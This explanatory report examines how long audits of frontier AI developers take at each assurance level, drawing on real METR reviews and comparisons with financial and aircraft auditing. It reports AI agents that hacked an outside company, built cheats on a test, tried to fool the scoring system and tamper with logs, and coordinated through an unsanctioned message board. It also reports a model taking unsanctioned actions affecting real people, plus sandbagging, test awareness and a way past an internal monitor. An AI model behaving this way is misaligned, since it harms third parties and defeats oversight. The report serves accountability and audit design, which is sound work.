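# How long audits of frontier AI developers take, and when high-assurance audits could become possible

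## What is an audit of an AI developer, and what does "how long" mean?

In an audit of a frontier AI developer, independent outsiders with access to non-public information check whether the company's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices meet the relevant standards. Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are companies that build general-purpose AI systems no more than about a year behind the most capable ones. Outside auditors have long checked company accounts, aircraft and consumer products, but AI auditing is new. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet existed for what a rigorous audit entails.

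Politicians and companies are already promising audits. Under a White House accord, an "independent external auditor" would assess whether companies' internal controls work (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Six companies have since agreed to hire such auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). What those auditors could establish, and by when, depends on what "audit" and "how long" mean.

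### What the auditors examine

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models, systems, computing hardware and governance. A model is the trained network. A system is the model plus everything the company adds to it, such as standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, and tools for searching the web or running code. For hardware, auditors would check how much computing power the company has, what runs on its machines, and how well it protects them. Governance covers who decides to train or release a model, how staff handle incidents, and whether people follow the written rules.

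An accurate audit of one model can still give a misleading picture of the company. Developers run many models at once, including test versions, variants for single customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. By Anthropic's own account, its most capable model in July 2026 was one it used only internally. An audit of the company's public models would not have covered that model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot by an independent evaluation group, covered AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part.

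A model's risk also depends on the system around it. A company can make a product more dangerous by switching on a new tool or loosening a filter, without changing the model itself. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still do harm inside a program that chains many steps and tools together. Strong outer controls, however, can keep the risk from a worrying model low. A thief who copies the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without any of the public service's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have lost AI research secrets to theft.

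They call the general mistake "abstraction error", which means treating a part as if it were the whole. They insist that such errors are not rare, but they argue from mechanisms like these and don't count cases. The mechanisms seem clear enough that anyone who wants to judge a company by a test of its model should have to justify doing so. Hardware records give auditors one way to notice what they haven't been shown. If a company can account for only part of its computing power, it may have used the rest to train or run a model that the auditors never saw. Tracking computing power for this purpose is called compute accounting.

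### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use several terms loosely for this work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" as an umbrella term for closely related efforts to assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI. Some of these jobs are much larger than others, which affects how long they take. An evaluation measures a property, such as how often a model can write working code to break into a computer. Verification confirms or refutes one specific claim, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used in training. An audit can include both. In an audit, a qualified outsider systematically examines evidence and concludes that stated information is accurate or that the company meets a standard. Assurance is the confidence that the audit justifies in that conclusion.

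Auditors also distinguish error from fraud, a distinction that Brundage and colleagues take from financial auditing. An error is an unintentional misstatement, such as copying an outdated test result into a safety report. Fraud is intentional deception, such as leaving a second, riskier model off the list that the company gives the auditor. Auditors can catch many errors by comparing documents with one another and repeating some of the tests. To rule out fraud, they need completeness, meaning confidence that they have seen everything that could change the conclusion. Showing that nothing is missing is much harder than checking the evidence provided, and it accounts for much of the extra effort at the higher levels of assurance.

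### Access and safety cases

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, much as a customer does. Gray-box access also reveals some of the model's inner workings, such as its written intermediate reasoning or its "logits", the raw scores used to choose the next piece of text. White-box access reveals everything, including the weights, the architecture and the activations, which are the values the model computes internally. The boundaries are not firm. Brundage and colleagues class reasoning and logits as gray-box in their glossary, but elsewhere they list both alongside black-box access for their lowest level of assurance.

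An audit that examines only a model's outputs can give a false picture. Krywko describes work from August 2026 by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, in which researchers kept the tasks the same and varied the identity they presented to the models. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Auditors might therefore see better behaviour than the public does if the model identifies them as auditors.

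Auditing a company takes more than access to its models. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor given a million documents can be as stuck as one given none. He said auditors "need access to people, primarily."

It helps an auditor a great deal if the company has written a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a company might argue that its model lacks a certain dangerous skill, that its tests would have revealed the skill, and that monitoring would catch any attempt to use it. The auditor can then challenge each step without having to guess what the company is relying on.

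### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, for stating how much confidence an audit justifies:

- **AAL-1 (limited):** a time-bounded audit of one system, in which the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust.
- **AAL-2 (moderate):** a broader audit of systems and company practices, which rests mainly on evidence that the auditors gathered themselves.
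- **AAL-3 (high):** standing oversight with white-box access and the authority to examine anything, strong enough to expose most concealment.
- **AAL-4 (very high):** continuous verification meant to hold up even against a well-resourced company that is determined to cheat, as the verification of an arms-control treaty must.

The levels describe how confident the auditor is, so a high level doesn't mean the company did well. An AAL-3 audit could conclude, with high assurance, that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

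The scale comes from a paper published on 15 January 2026. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy researcher who co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank that launched the same day (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). AVERI aims to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal, so it is not neutral on whether they are worth having. It does not intend to become an audit firm, though Brundage mentions plans for pilot audits in *The Launch of AVERI*.

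The paper has 48 authors from more than two dozen organisations, including universities, think tanks and groups such as METR that carry out assessments. That breadth gives some weight to its vocabulary but much less to its forecasts. A note on the first page warns that authorship does not entail endorsement of every claim, so the dates are not necessarily a view that all 48 share. The paper says that frontier AI auditing, in its full sense of the term, had not yet begun at the time of writing. It counts a few recent reviews as AAL-1, but concedes that such reviews would not qualify as audits by the standards of some other fields.

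### Three meanings of "how long"

"How long" can refer to an audit's engagement duration, a readiness date or a validity period. For example, in early 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, meaning harmful actions the model might take on its own. METR (2026) reviewed the version of 11 February, received a revised version on 3 March and published its review on 12 March.

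Engagement duration is the time from the start of an audit to its conclusion, or the length of a standing arrangement. In this case, the published review is dated 29 days after Anthropic's report, which suggests an engagement of about a month, although METR may have started before the report's final date.

The readiness date is the first date on which anyone could carry out audits at a given level. It depends on the state of methods and institutions, so it can't be inferred from the 29 days. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published on 28 October 2025, covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Brundage and colleagues count it among the first AAL-1 audits. If they are right, the readiness date for AAL-1 was October 2025 or earlier.

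An audit's validity period is how long people can rely on its conclusion. When Anthropic revised its Opus 4.6 report after less than three weeks, METR wrote a second review to cover the changes. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk from models deployed "as of Summer 2025" but was published in late October, so some of its validity period had passed before outsiders could read it. Anthropic also argued that the report's conclusion would hold for future models within a specified scope. By that argument, the conclusion lapses when a new model falls outside the scope, rather than after a set time.

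Brundage and colleagues give the duration of an AAL-3 audit as a "multiyear engagement", which refers to how long the lead auditor stays. Findings could come out throughout that time, because auditors would review major training runs and releases as they happen, and certifications would lapse or drop a level after important changes. Brundage and colleagues give no figure for how soon the first finding would arrive.

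If AAL-3 audits become possible in early 2027, there might not be a completed one by then, because someone must still hire the auditors, grant them access and wait for a first conclusion. Likewise, the 31 December deadline in the White House plan applies only to hiring auditors, so a company could meet it and still have no audit finding for months.

A more thorough audit also takes longer, so its conclusions are more likely to be out of date by the time it is finished. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. If an audit takes four months and the company changes its product every month, the finished report describes an old version of the product. Auditors can address this by continuing to monitor the company after they report, so the scale calls for some continuous monitoring from AAL-2 upwards, meaning automated checks that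 report when an audited system or practice changes.

Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-1 audit takes from a few weeks to a few months and an AAL-2 audit takes months at least. In their estimate, AAL-3 requires a multiyear engagement and AAL-4 a continuous one. In January 2026, they judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but those two dates were uncertain and depended on significant investment soon.

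## How much time does each level of assurance need, and why?

At each higher level of Brundage and colleagues' scale, auditors check more of the company's claims instead of taking its word for them. This checking takes up most of the extra time. The rest is spent waiting for evidence that won't exist until the company next trains or releases a model. The table lists the arrangements Brundage and colleagues envisage.

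| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Who audits | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a small number of months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Specialist evaluators such as METR | The company's written statements are true |
| AAL-2 | Months, at least | About $1 million or more | An accredited lead auditor, perhaps with subcontractors | The sampled areas are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
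| AAL-3 | A multiyear engagement | Several million dollars a year | Several accredited auditors, inspected by an oversight body | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Accredited auditors, probably with government involvement | The hardware supply chain and the cryptography are sound |

### AAL-1 and AAL-2

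At AAL-1 the auditor examines one system, mostly from the outside. The company provides several versions of the model through an API, which lets the auditor send inputs and collect outputs. The auditor can switch the safety filters on and off to see how much of the system's good behaviour depends on them. The auditor mainly runs private tests for dangerous skills, such as hacking or manipulation, but also does a little red-teaming, which means attacking the system to find where its safeguards fail. Evidence about the company itself is limited to an organisation chart, a few interviews about who reports to whom, and signed statements about how the company trained the model.

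An auditor can use this evidence to catch some honest mistakes and confirm that the company has made a serious effort to follow its rules, but the evidence would probably not expose fraud.

AAL-2 auditors read far more and check what they read. They see samples of training and testing logs, some of the training data, records of how the company allocated its computing power, reports of past incidents and unredacted safety cases. They rerun a sample of the company's tests to check whether staff ran them as described, and they look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to avoid triggering a safety threshold. They also compute a statistical signature for the model to check whether the public uses the version they tested. They interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams and compare the answers with release checklists and decision records.

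After this work, the auditor can say, as in one of the paper's example conclusions, that it has "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". A release gate is a set of conditions a model must meet before launch. AAL-2 auditors can also expose careless safety work, basic security failures and companies that report only their most flattering test results. They can still miss undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment and problems in areas they didn't sample. The auditors also face stricter rules at this level, including a waiting period for people who move between the company and the audit firm.

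A three-month audit could be at either of these levels, so its length alone is a poor guide to how much confidence it justifies. An auditor could spend a year sending inputs to a public model and never reach AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

### AAL-3 and AAL-4

AAL-3 auditors have white-box access, can examine whatever they choose, and directly verify every part of the safety case that matters to the conclusion. They also have detailed logs and compute accounting, with cryptographic evidence of where the records came from. An auditor at this level might conclude that "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold". To rule out such runs, the auditor needs an account of all the company's significant computing power for the whole period, not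 just a sample.

The need for auditors to stay at the company explains much of the jump from months to years. Brundage and colleagues point out that small actions, such as disabling a safety feature or carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, can have large consequences. Even a perfect inspection in March can't rule out either one in April, and a longer inspection would leave the same gap once it ended. To vouch for how a company handles training and release, auditors would need to follow at least one model through both.

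An AAL-3 audit should reveal major hidden training runs but could miss very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment or collusion among several parties. To make collusion harder, Brundage and colleagues want several auditors, none of which depends on a single client for revenue or mixes auditing with consulting. An oversight body would receive the unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself.

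AAL-4 auditors plan for a company that is trying to cheat. The level is meant to provide "very high assurance", a term with no settled meaning in auditing. Brundage and colleagues think such audits might one day be needed to check an agreement between the United States and China on basic AI safety, or because AI has become so dangerous that little doubt is acceptable. In their example, auditors confirm that a company stayed under an agreed limit on computing power by using "hardware attestation", in which computing equipment produces evidence of what it has run. Governments would probably have to take part, since some of the information is secret and someone must enforce the result. Even then, a company could escape detection with a new trick, compromised chips or an unknown flaw in the cryptography.

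In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 at least "very difficult" and AAL-4 infeasible. Their durations for these two levels therefore describe proposed audits, whereas some pilots support the AAL-1 figure.

### What the work would cost

Brundage and colleagues give their cost figures "with very high uncertainty" and say that much depends on an audit's scope. They think automation and reusing infrastructure could lower costs. But auditors may want to spend more on computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel the savings.

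By a rough calculation, the cost and duration estimates for the two lower levels are at least consistent with each other. The calculation assumes that one auditor costs $2,000 a day, an invented round number, and leaves out the cost of computing power. An AAL-1 budget then pays for 150 to 300 auditor-days, or six to twelve weeks for a team of five. A million dollars pays for 500 auditor-days, or about three months for a team of eight.

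The estimate for the higher levels looks low by the same arithmetic. If "several million" means $4 million a year, it pays for 2,000 auditor-days, or about nine full-time auditors. They would have to keep up with every major training run and release at a company with thousands of employees. Nine seems too few unless software does much of the monitoring, and Brundage and colleagues expect extensive automated monitoring at this level.

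These are not large sums by the standards of financial auditing. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) paid an average of nearly $2.3 million for their audits in fiscal year 2022, according to Audit Analytics' *2023 Audit Fees Report* (2023). An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost less than half that average, which covers roughly 7,300 companies, most far smaller than Google or Meta.

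### Where the time goes

Before testing starts, the company and the auditor have to agree on what the auditor may examine, how it may store the information and when the company can cut off access. They usually negotiate a confidential contract from scratch, because the field has few standard terms. Privacy law may limit access to some datasets, and export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain material. The company may also want auditors to work in its offices or on laptops that it monitors. Arranging all this takes longer when the auditor needs deeper access, because a company has more to lose from a leak of its weights than from a few thousand extra queries to its model.

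Repeating the company's tests is often slow. Brundage and colleagues list some of the problems: faults that show up only after hours of testing, very large models that time out, and tight limits on how many queries an auditor can send. Sometimes the company updates the model partway through, and the earlier results no longer apply. An auditor who can't tell whether a strange result comes from the model or from the interface has to ask the company's engineers and wait for an answer.

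Interviews also take time. An auditor can read a release policy in an afternoon, but to find out whether people follow it, the auditor has to talk to the staff who wrote it, the staff who apply it and perhaps the engineer who once asked for an exception. If their accounts conflict with one another or with the written record, the auditor has to question the staff again and recheck the documents.

Some of the delay comes from waiting for events. To see how a company decides whether to release a model, the auditor has to be there when it decides. A larger team can read old logs faster but can't make the next launch come sooner. An auditor who arrives just after a launch can reconstruct the decision from emails and minutes, which is quicker but gives the company more opportunity to alter the record.

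Higher-level audits take more work at every step because the auditors check what lower-level auditors accept on trust. For example, a company might state how much computing power it used to train a model. An AAL-1 auditor can simply file the signed statement. An AAL-2 auditor compares it with the company's records of how it allocated its machines, which might take days or weeks. An AAL-3 auditor also needs to know that those records cover all the machines, and has to keep checking as new ones arrive.

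At the end of the audit, the company can correct factual errors in the draft and supply evidence the auditors missed. Brundage and colleagues want the final record to include the company's objections where appropriate, and they suggest arbitration for disputes the two sides can't settle. They also want limits on this stage so that a company can't delay an unwelcome report indefinitely.

### A worked example: sampling records

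Auditors can rarely read everything, so they take samples. Suppose a company has 100,000 records of staff approving changes to its models' safeguards, and a share *p* of those records are faulty, perhaps because nobody with the right authority signed them. If an auditor picks one record at random, the chance that it is sound is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* random records are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence of seeing at least one faulty record, the auditor has to bring that chance down to 5%, which gives:

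*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The auditor needs to check 299 records if 1% of them are faulty, and 2,995 if 0.1% are. When faults are rare, the number of records needed is close to 3 divided by the fraction that are faulty, so a fault that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as much work to find.

Suppose an auditor can check 15 records a day (another invented rate), including time to find the supporting documents and ask about anything odd. The sample of 299 takes about 20 auditor-days, so a team of five finishes in four days. The sample of 2,995 takes about 200 auditor-days, or eight weeks for the same team. At $2,000 per auditor-day, the larger sample would cost $400,000, as much as a whole AAL-1 audit, and the team would have answered only one question about one kind of record.

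Financial auditors usually need much smaller samples. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US listed companies. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, suggests that an auditor who relies heavily on a sample might tolerate a 5% rate of departures from a company's internal rules, and 10% or more if other evidence is available. By the formula above, the auditor would need only 59 records for a 5% rate and 29 for a 10% rate. These rates can be acceptable in accounting because a missing signature doesn't necessarily mean that the payment was wrong. But few people would call an AI developer secure if 5% of those who copied a model's weights had no permission to do so.

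The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every faulty record they examine. If they miss half of the faults, the larger sample has to double to 5,990 records, or about 400 auditor-days. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors also examine individually any item for which they can't accept the risk of sampling. At a frontier developer, those items would surely include every major training run and release.

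The calculation works only if every record has a chance of being picked, so a company can defeat the method by withholding the faulty ones. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 approvals are faulty and the company removes exactly those before handing over the rest. The auditor could check all 99,900 remaining records, which would take one person about 30 years at 15 a day, and find nothing wrong.

According to the standard, auditors of accounts also can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. They need another source that includes what the company left out. To find unrecorded sales, for example, they can start from shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the books. Compute accounting would similarly help AI auditors find what a company left out. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good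 reason, as financial auditors do.

### How long other audits take

Many software companies commission SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how they protect their customers' data. A Type 1 report covers the company's controls at a single moment, and a Type 2 report covers how they worked over a period. The American accountants' professional body sets no minimum period but suggests at least six months, according to *What Should You Consider When Determining SOC Report Testing Period* by Schneider Downs, an accounting firm. In *What are a few of the most common misconceptions about SOC 2*, Schneider Downs doubts that one or two months could support "reasonable assurance". Another firm, Linford & Company, reports that most Type 2 reports cover twelve months. Companies new to the process often start with three months, as Cloud Security Alliance's *What Should the Scope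 Period Be for My SOC 2 Type 2* describes, and best practice is then to move to annual reports.

These periods support the idea that a moderate level of assurance takes months, however many auditors a company hires. But they cover the time the company's controls ran under observation, and the auditors work for only part of that time. They also suit a company whose systems stay fairly stable. Schneider Downs suggests that a shorter period might be appropriate after a company changes its system, and a frontier developer changes its systems all the time. If an auditor insisted on six months with one model and one set of filters, the developer might never meet that requirement.

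Audits of company accounts look much faster, partly because auditors do much of their planning and testing before the financial year ends. The largest US listed companies must file their annual reports, including audited accounts, within 60 days of the year's end (Goodwin's *Evaluating Your Large Accelerated Filer Status This Year* (2024)). Auditors also return to the same company year after year, and they can ask a bank or a customer to confirm a figure, whereas an AI auditor has few outsiders to ask about a secret training run. Even so, when the SEC shortened the filing deadlines in 2002, it phased in the change over three years to give companies and their auditors time to adjust.

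The 60 days also don't show that auditors can rule out deception quickly. Brundage and colleagues describe financial auditing's record on deliberate fraud as weak. They cite the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor earned $25 million from auditing it and $27 million from consulting for it.

Aircraft certification is at the other extreme. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft, and three to five years for a major change to an existing one. *From idea to the sky*, published by the FAA's European counterpart, EASA, gives five to seven years for a large passenger aircraft. In the longest phase, according to EASA's *Aircraft certification*, the manufacturer shows that the design complies with the rules. The Boeing 787 took eight years to certify, and Siemens puts the FAA's own work on it at more than 200,000 hours.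 That is about 14 people working full time for eight years, not far from the nine that $4 million a year would pay for at AAL-3.

Much of that time passes while the manufacturer is still designing, building and testing the aircraft, so the certifiers spend part of it waiting for work they can check. They also work from settled rules. FAA's *How it Works* (2026) stresses that applicants know exactly which standards they must meet, whereas AI developers and their auditors have no such list. A five-year check is worthwhile for an airliner because it stays in service for decades, but an AI model may be obsolete before a five-year audit is half finished.

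A long process guarantees little if the auditor relies on the wrong people, as the Boeing 737 MAX shows. The FAA spent about five years certifying it, from January 2012 to March 2017, but two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Brundage and colleagues blame heavy reliance on the manufacturer, and write that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts. The FAA says it has never let companies certify their own aircraft, and describes the arrangement as delegation under strict oversight. Either way, Boeing employees did much of the checking, and in an internal survey 39% of them reported "undue pressure" from management.

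## How long have real assessments taken?

Outside assessors have spent between six days and about eleven weeks working with non-public evidence. METR carried out every assessment in the table below, two of them with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Lengths marked "between documents" run between the dates of the company's report and METR's review, which bound the work but don't show exactly how long it took.

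| What METR assessed | Dates | Length | Staff | What METR couldn't check or settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | 69 days | A small team | Anthropic's estimates of training compute |
| Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 12 March 2026 | 29 days between documents | – | Whether the model could hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests |
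| AI agents inside four companies | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | 28-day window | – | Whatever a company kept back |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents | Around July 2026 | Three weeks | – | Whether OpenAI's repairs worked |
| A hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents | Published by 27 August 2026 | Six days on site | Three people | Most events outside the week that OpenAI put in scope |
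| Misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report | 14 August to 20 October 2026 | 67 days between documents | Three authors | Anything beyond the report itself |
| AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | 78 days | About 2.5 full-time | How Anthropic divides its computing power |

### Reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

The 2025 review is the best documented. METR dates its official start to 20 August, when Anthropic sent a small METR team a draft of its report, though a few staff had already commented informally on earlier drafts. The team read the unredacted report, a critique by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, and samples of test data. It also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous skill.

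The checklist led Anthropic to correct an error. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses marks for suspicious reasoning may learn to stop writing it down but keep reasoning that way. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

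To check the company's answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and that person's account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the company's. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to the new one. Ten weeks was enough to question the company closely, but the reviewers still took important facts on trust, as the AAL-1 description suggests they would.

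Much of the time seems to have been spent exchanging drafts. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR received the final version of Anthropic's report on 26 October, two days before both documents were published. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low.

In the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers exposed problems that its report didn't mention. For example, an automated scan of the model's training environments had failed on 4% of them, and an experiment on covert sabotage had methodological flaws. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed with the overall conclusion, but they were "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely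 to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. They suspected the model could often tell when it was being tested. They also thought a small staff survey, the main evidence that the model's abilities were limited, wouldn't reliably catch a worrying new skill.

METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Post-release evidence also mattered in May, when METR (2026) published a review of a different Anthropic argument, that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Among other weaknesses, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of what had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own test results.

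In both cases, part of the reassurance came from watching a model the public was already using. An auditor who must report before a launch can't wait for that evidence, and a longer review of the company's documents wouldn't supply it.

The dates fit Brundage and colleagues' estimate for AAL-1. The 2025 review is weak support, because Brundage and colleagues already knew of it and some of them work at METR. The 2026 reviews are a slightly better test, although their exact lengths are uncertain.

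### The October 2026 review

Anthropic published a much larger risk report on 14 August 2026. It ran to 186 pages and covered February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had raised its own rating of misalignment risk, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic gave several reasons for the conclusion in its *Risk Report* (2026). It claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skill to cause harm unnoticed. Based on how it trained the models and how they did in its tests, it also claimed that they were very unlikely to have a kind of severe misalignment that it hadn't discovered and that was present across all of their behaviour. If a model did misbehave, Anthropic expected monitoring and other safeguards to prevent much of the harm. It also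 listed some ways its argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

METR published its response on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the internal version of the report. That document was longer than the one METR reviewed in 2025, and the models to assess were far more capable. In 2025, METR had also put questions to staff, obtained further documents and interviewed an employee.

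Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They reached that view mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They put much less weight on the safeguards and alignment training, which make up most of what Anthropic can control. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is their most damaging objection, because a reassuring result provides very little evidence of safety if the test would give much the same result for a dangerous model.

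The reviewers' other main doubt was about monitoring. They concluded that it was weaker than the public evidence suggested after seeing examples in the internal report that Anthropic had left out of the 186-page public version. Even a light review can therefore be useful if the reviewers have access to non-public information.

But a reviewer who only reads a company's reports can't learn much more than the company already knows. In the same report, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers (filters that screen for dangerous requests) had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. To find such a gap before the company does, a reviewer would have to test the filter or inspect its logs.

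Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's check. The two publications were 67 days apart, but that doesn't reliably show how long they spent, because three people could have done work of this kind in a couple of weeks.

### Working inside the companies

In METR's pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it direct access to their most capable internal model or models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but couldn't make one that would be very hard to stop.

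The pilot's findings cover a 28-day "assessment window", but the whole engagement took longer because METR also had to write a private report for each company, wait for each to approve what METR could disclose, and circulate a draft a week before the planned publication. Any company could have left before giving that approval, and the public would not have known. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central, partly to protect its working relationships. The pilot therefore shows what METR could learn from a month of good access, under those terms, to companies that chose to stay.

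Narrower assessments took less time. One METR employee spent three weeks on an exercise inside Anthropic, ai.rud.is reports. METR and Redwood spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found ways to get past the system that monitors its internal agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this. The three weeks don't include the second visit an auditor would need to confirm the repairs.

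The quickest investigation followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to the report's opening, which beSpacific (2026) reprinted. That is at most 18 person-days on site.

The investigators learned a lot in that time. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked throughout a test called ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

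The investigators knew which event to look into and which week it happened, and the company wanted an explanation. But OpenAI had limited the scope to that week. Six days may be enough to explain one known incident, but they are hardly enough to rule out others.

### Tests before release

Government institutes usually test a model rather than a company. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which both had other names at the time, published reports on their joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (November 2024) and OpenAI's o1 (December 2024). They warned that their time and resources had been limited. Both reports were published after the models' release, so their dates don't show how long the testers had before release.

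The same is true of METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published in November 2025, the month the model came out. METR estimated that the model could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person around 2 hours and 42 minutes. This estimate is useful for judging whether a model could do much damage on its own, but it covers only one model, and the public can learn little from it about OpenAI's practices.

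Testers have complained that they get too little time. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its latest models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The same month, METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and expected that more effort would have drawn better performance from the model.

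OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it was confident in its methods. Automation is a reasonable answer for tests that already exist, but it doesn't fully address the GPT-4 tester's point that people needed time to discover what to test for. Brundage and colleagues make the related complaint that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments.

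Analysing the results can take longer than producing them. In one AISI evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI reported the problem on 4 August, and Anthropic published its analysis of those nine runs on 23 October, 80 days later. These dates don't show how long the test took, but a testing window of a few days would be too short for such an investigation.

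More time also does little good if companies ignore the findings. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Casper and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. They counted 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk, and for 154 of these they found no specific, proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Some companies may have fixed problems quietly, but outsiders usually can't tell whether they did.

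### The auditing game

It is hard to tell whether auditors missed anything in a real assessment, because nobody knows everything there was to find. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) avoided this problem by building a model with a known flaw. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained the model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those biases. This gave the model a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly.

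Four teams had three days to investigate without being told the objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, provoked the model into behaving in revealing ways, and used interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns in a model's internal activity. The fourth team had only black-box access and did not find the objective.

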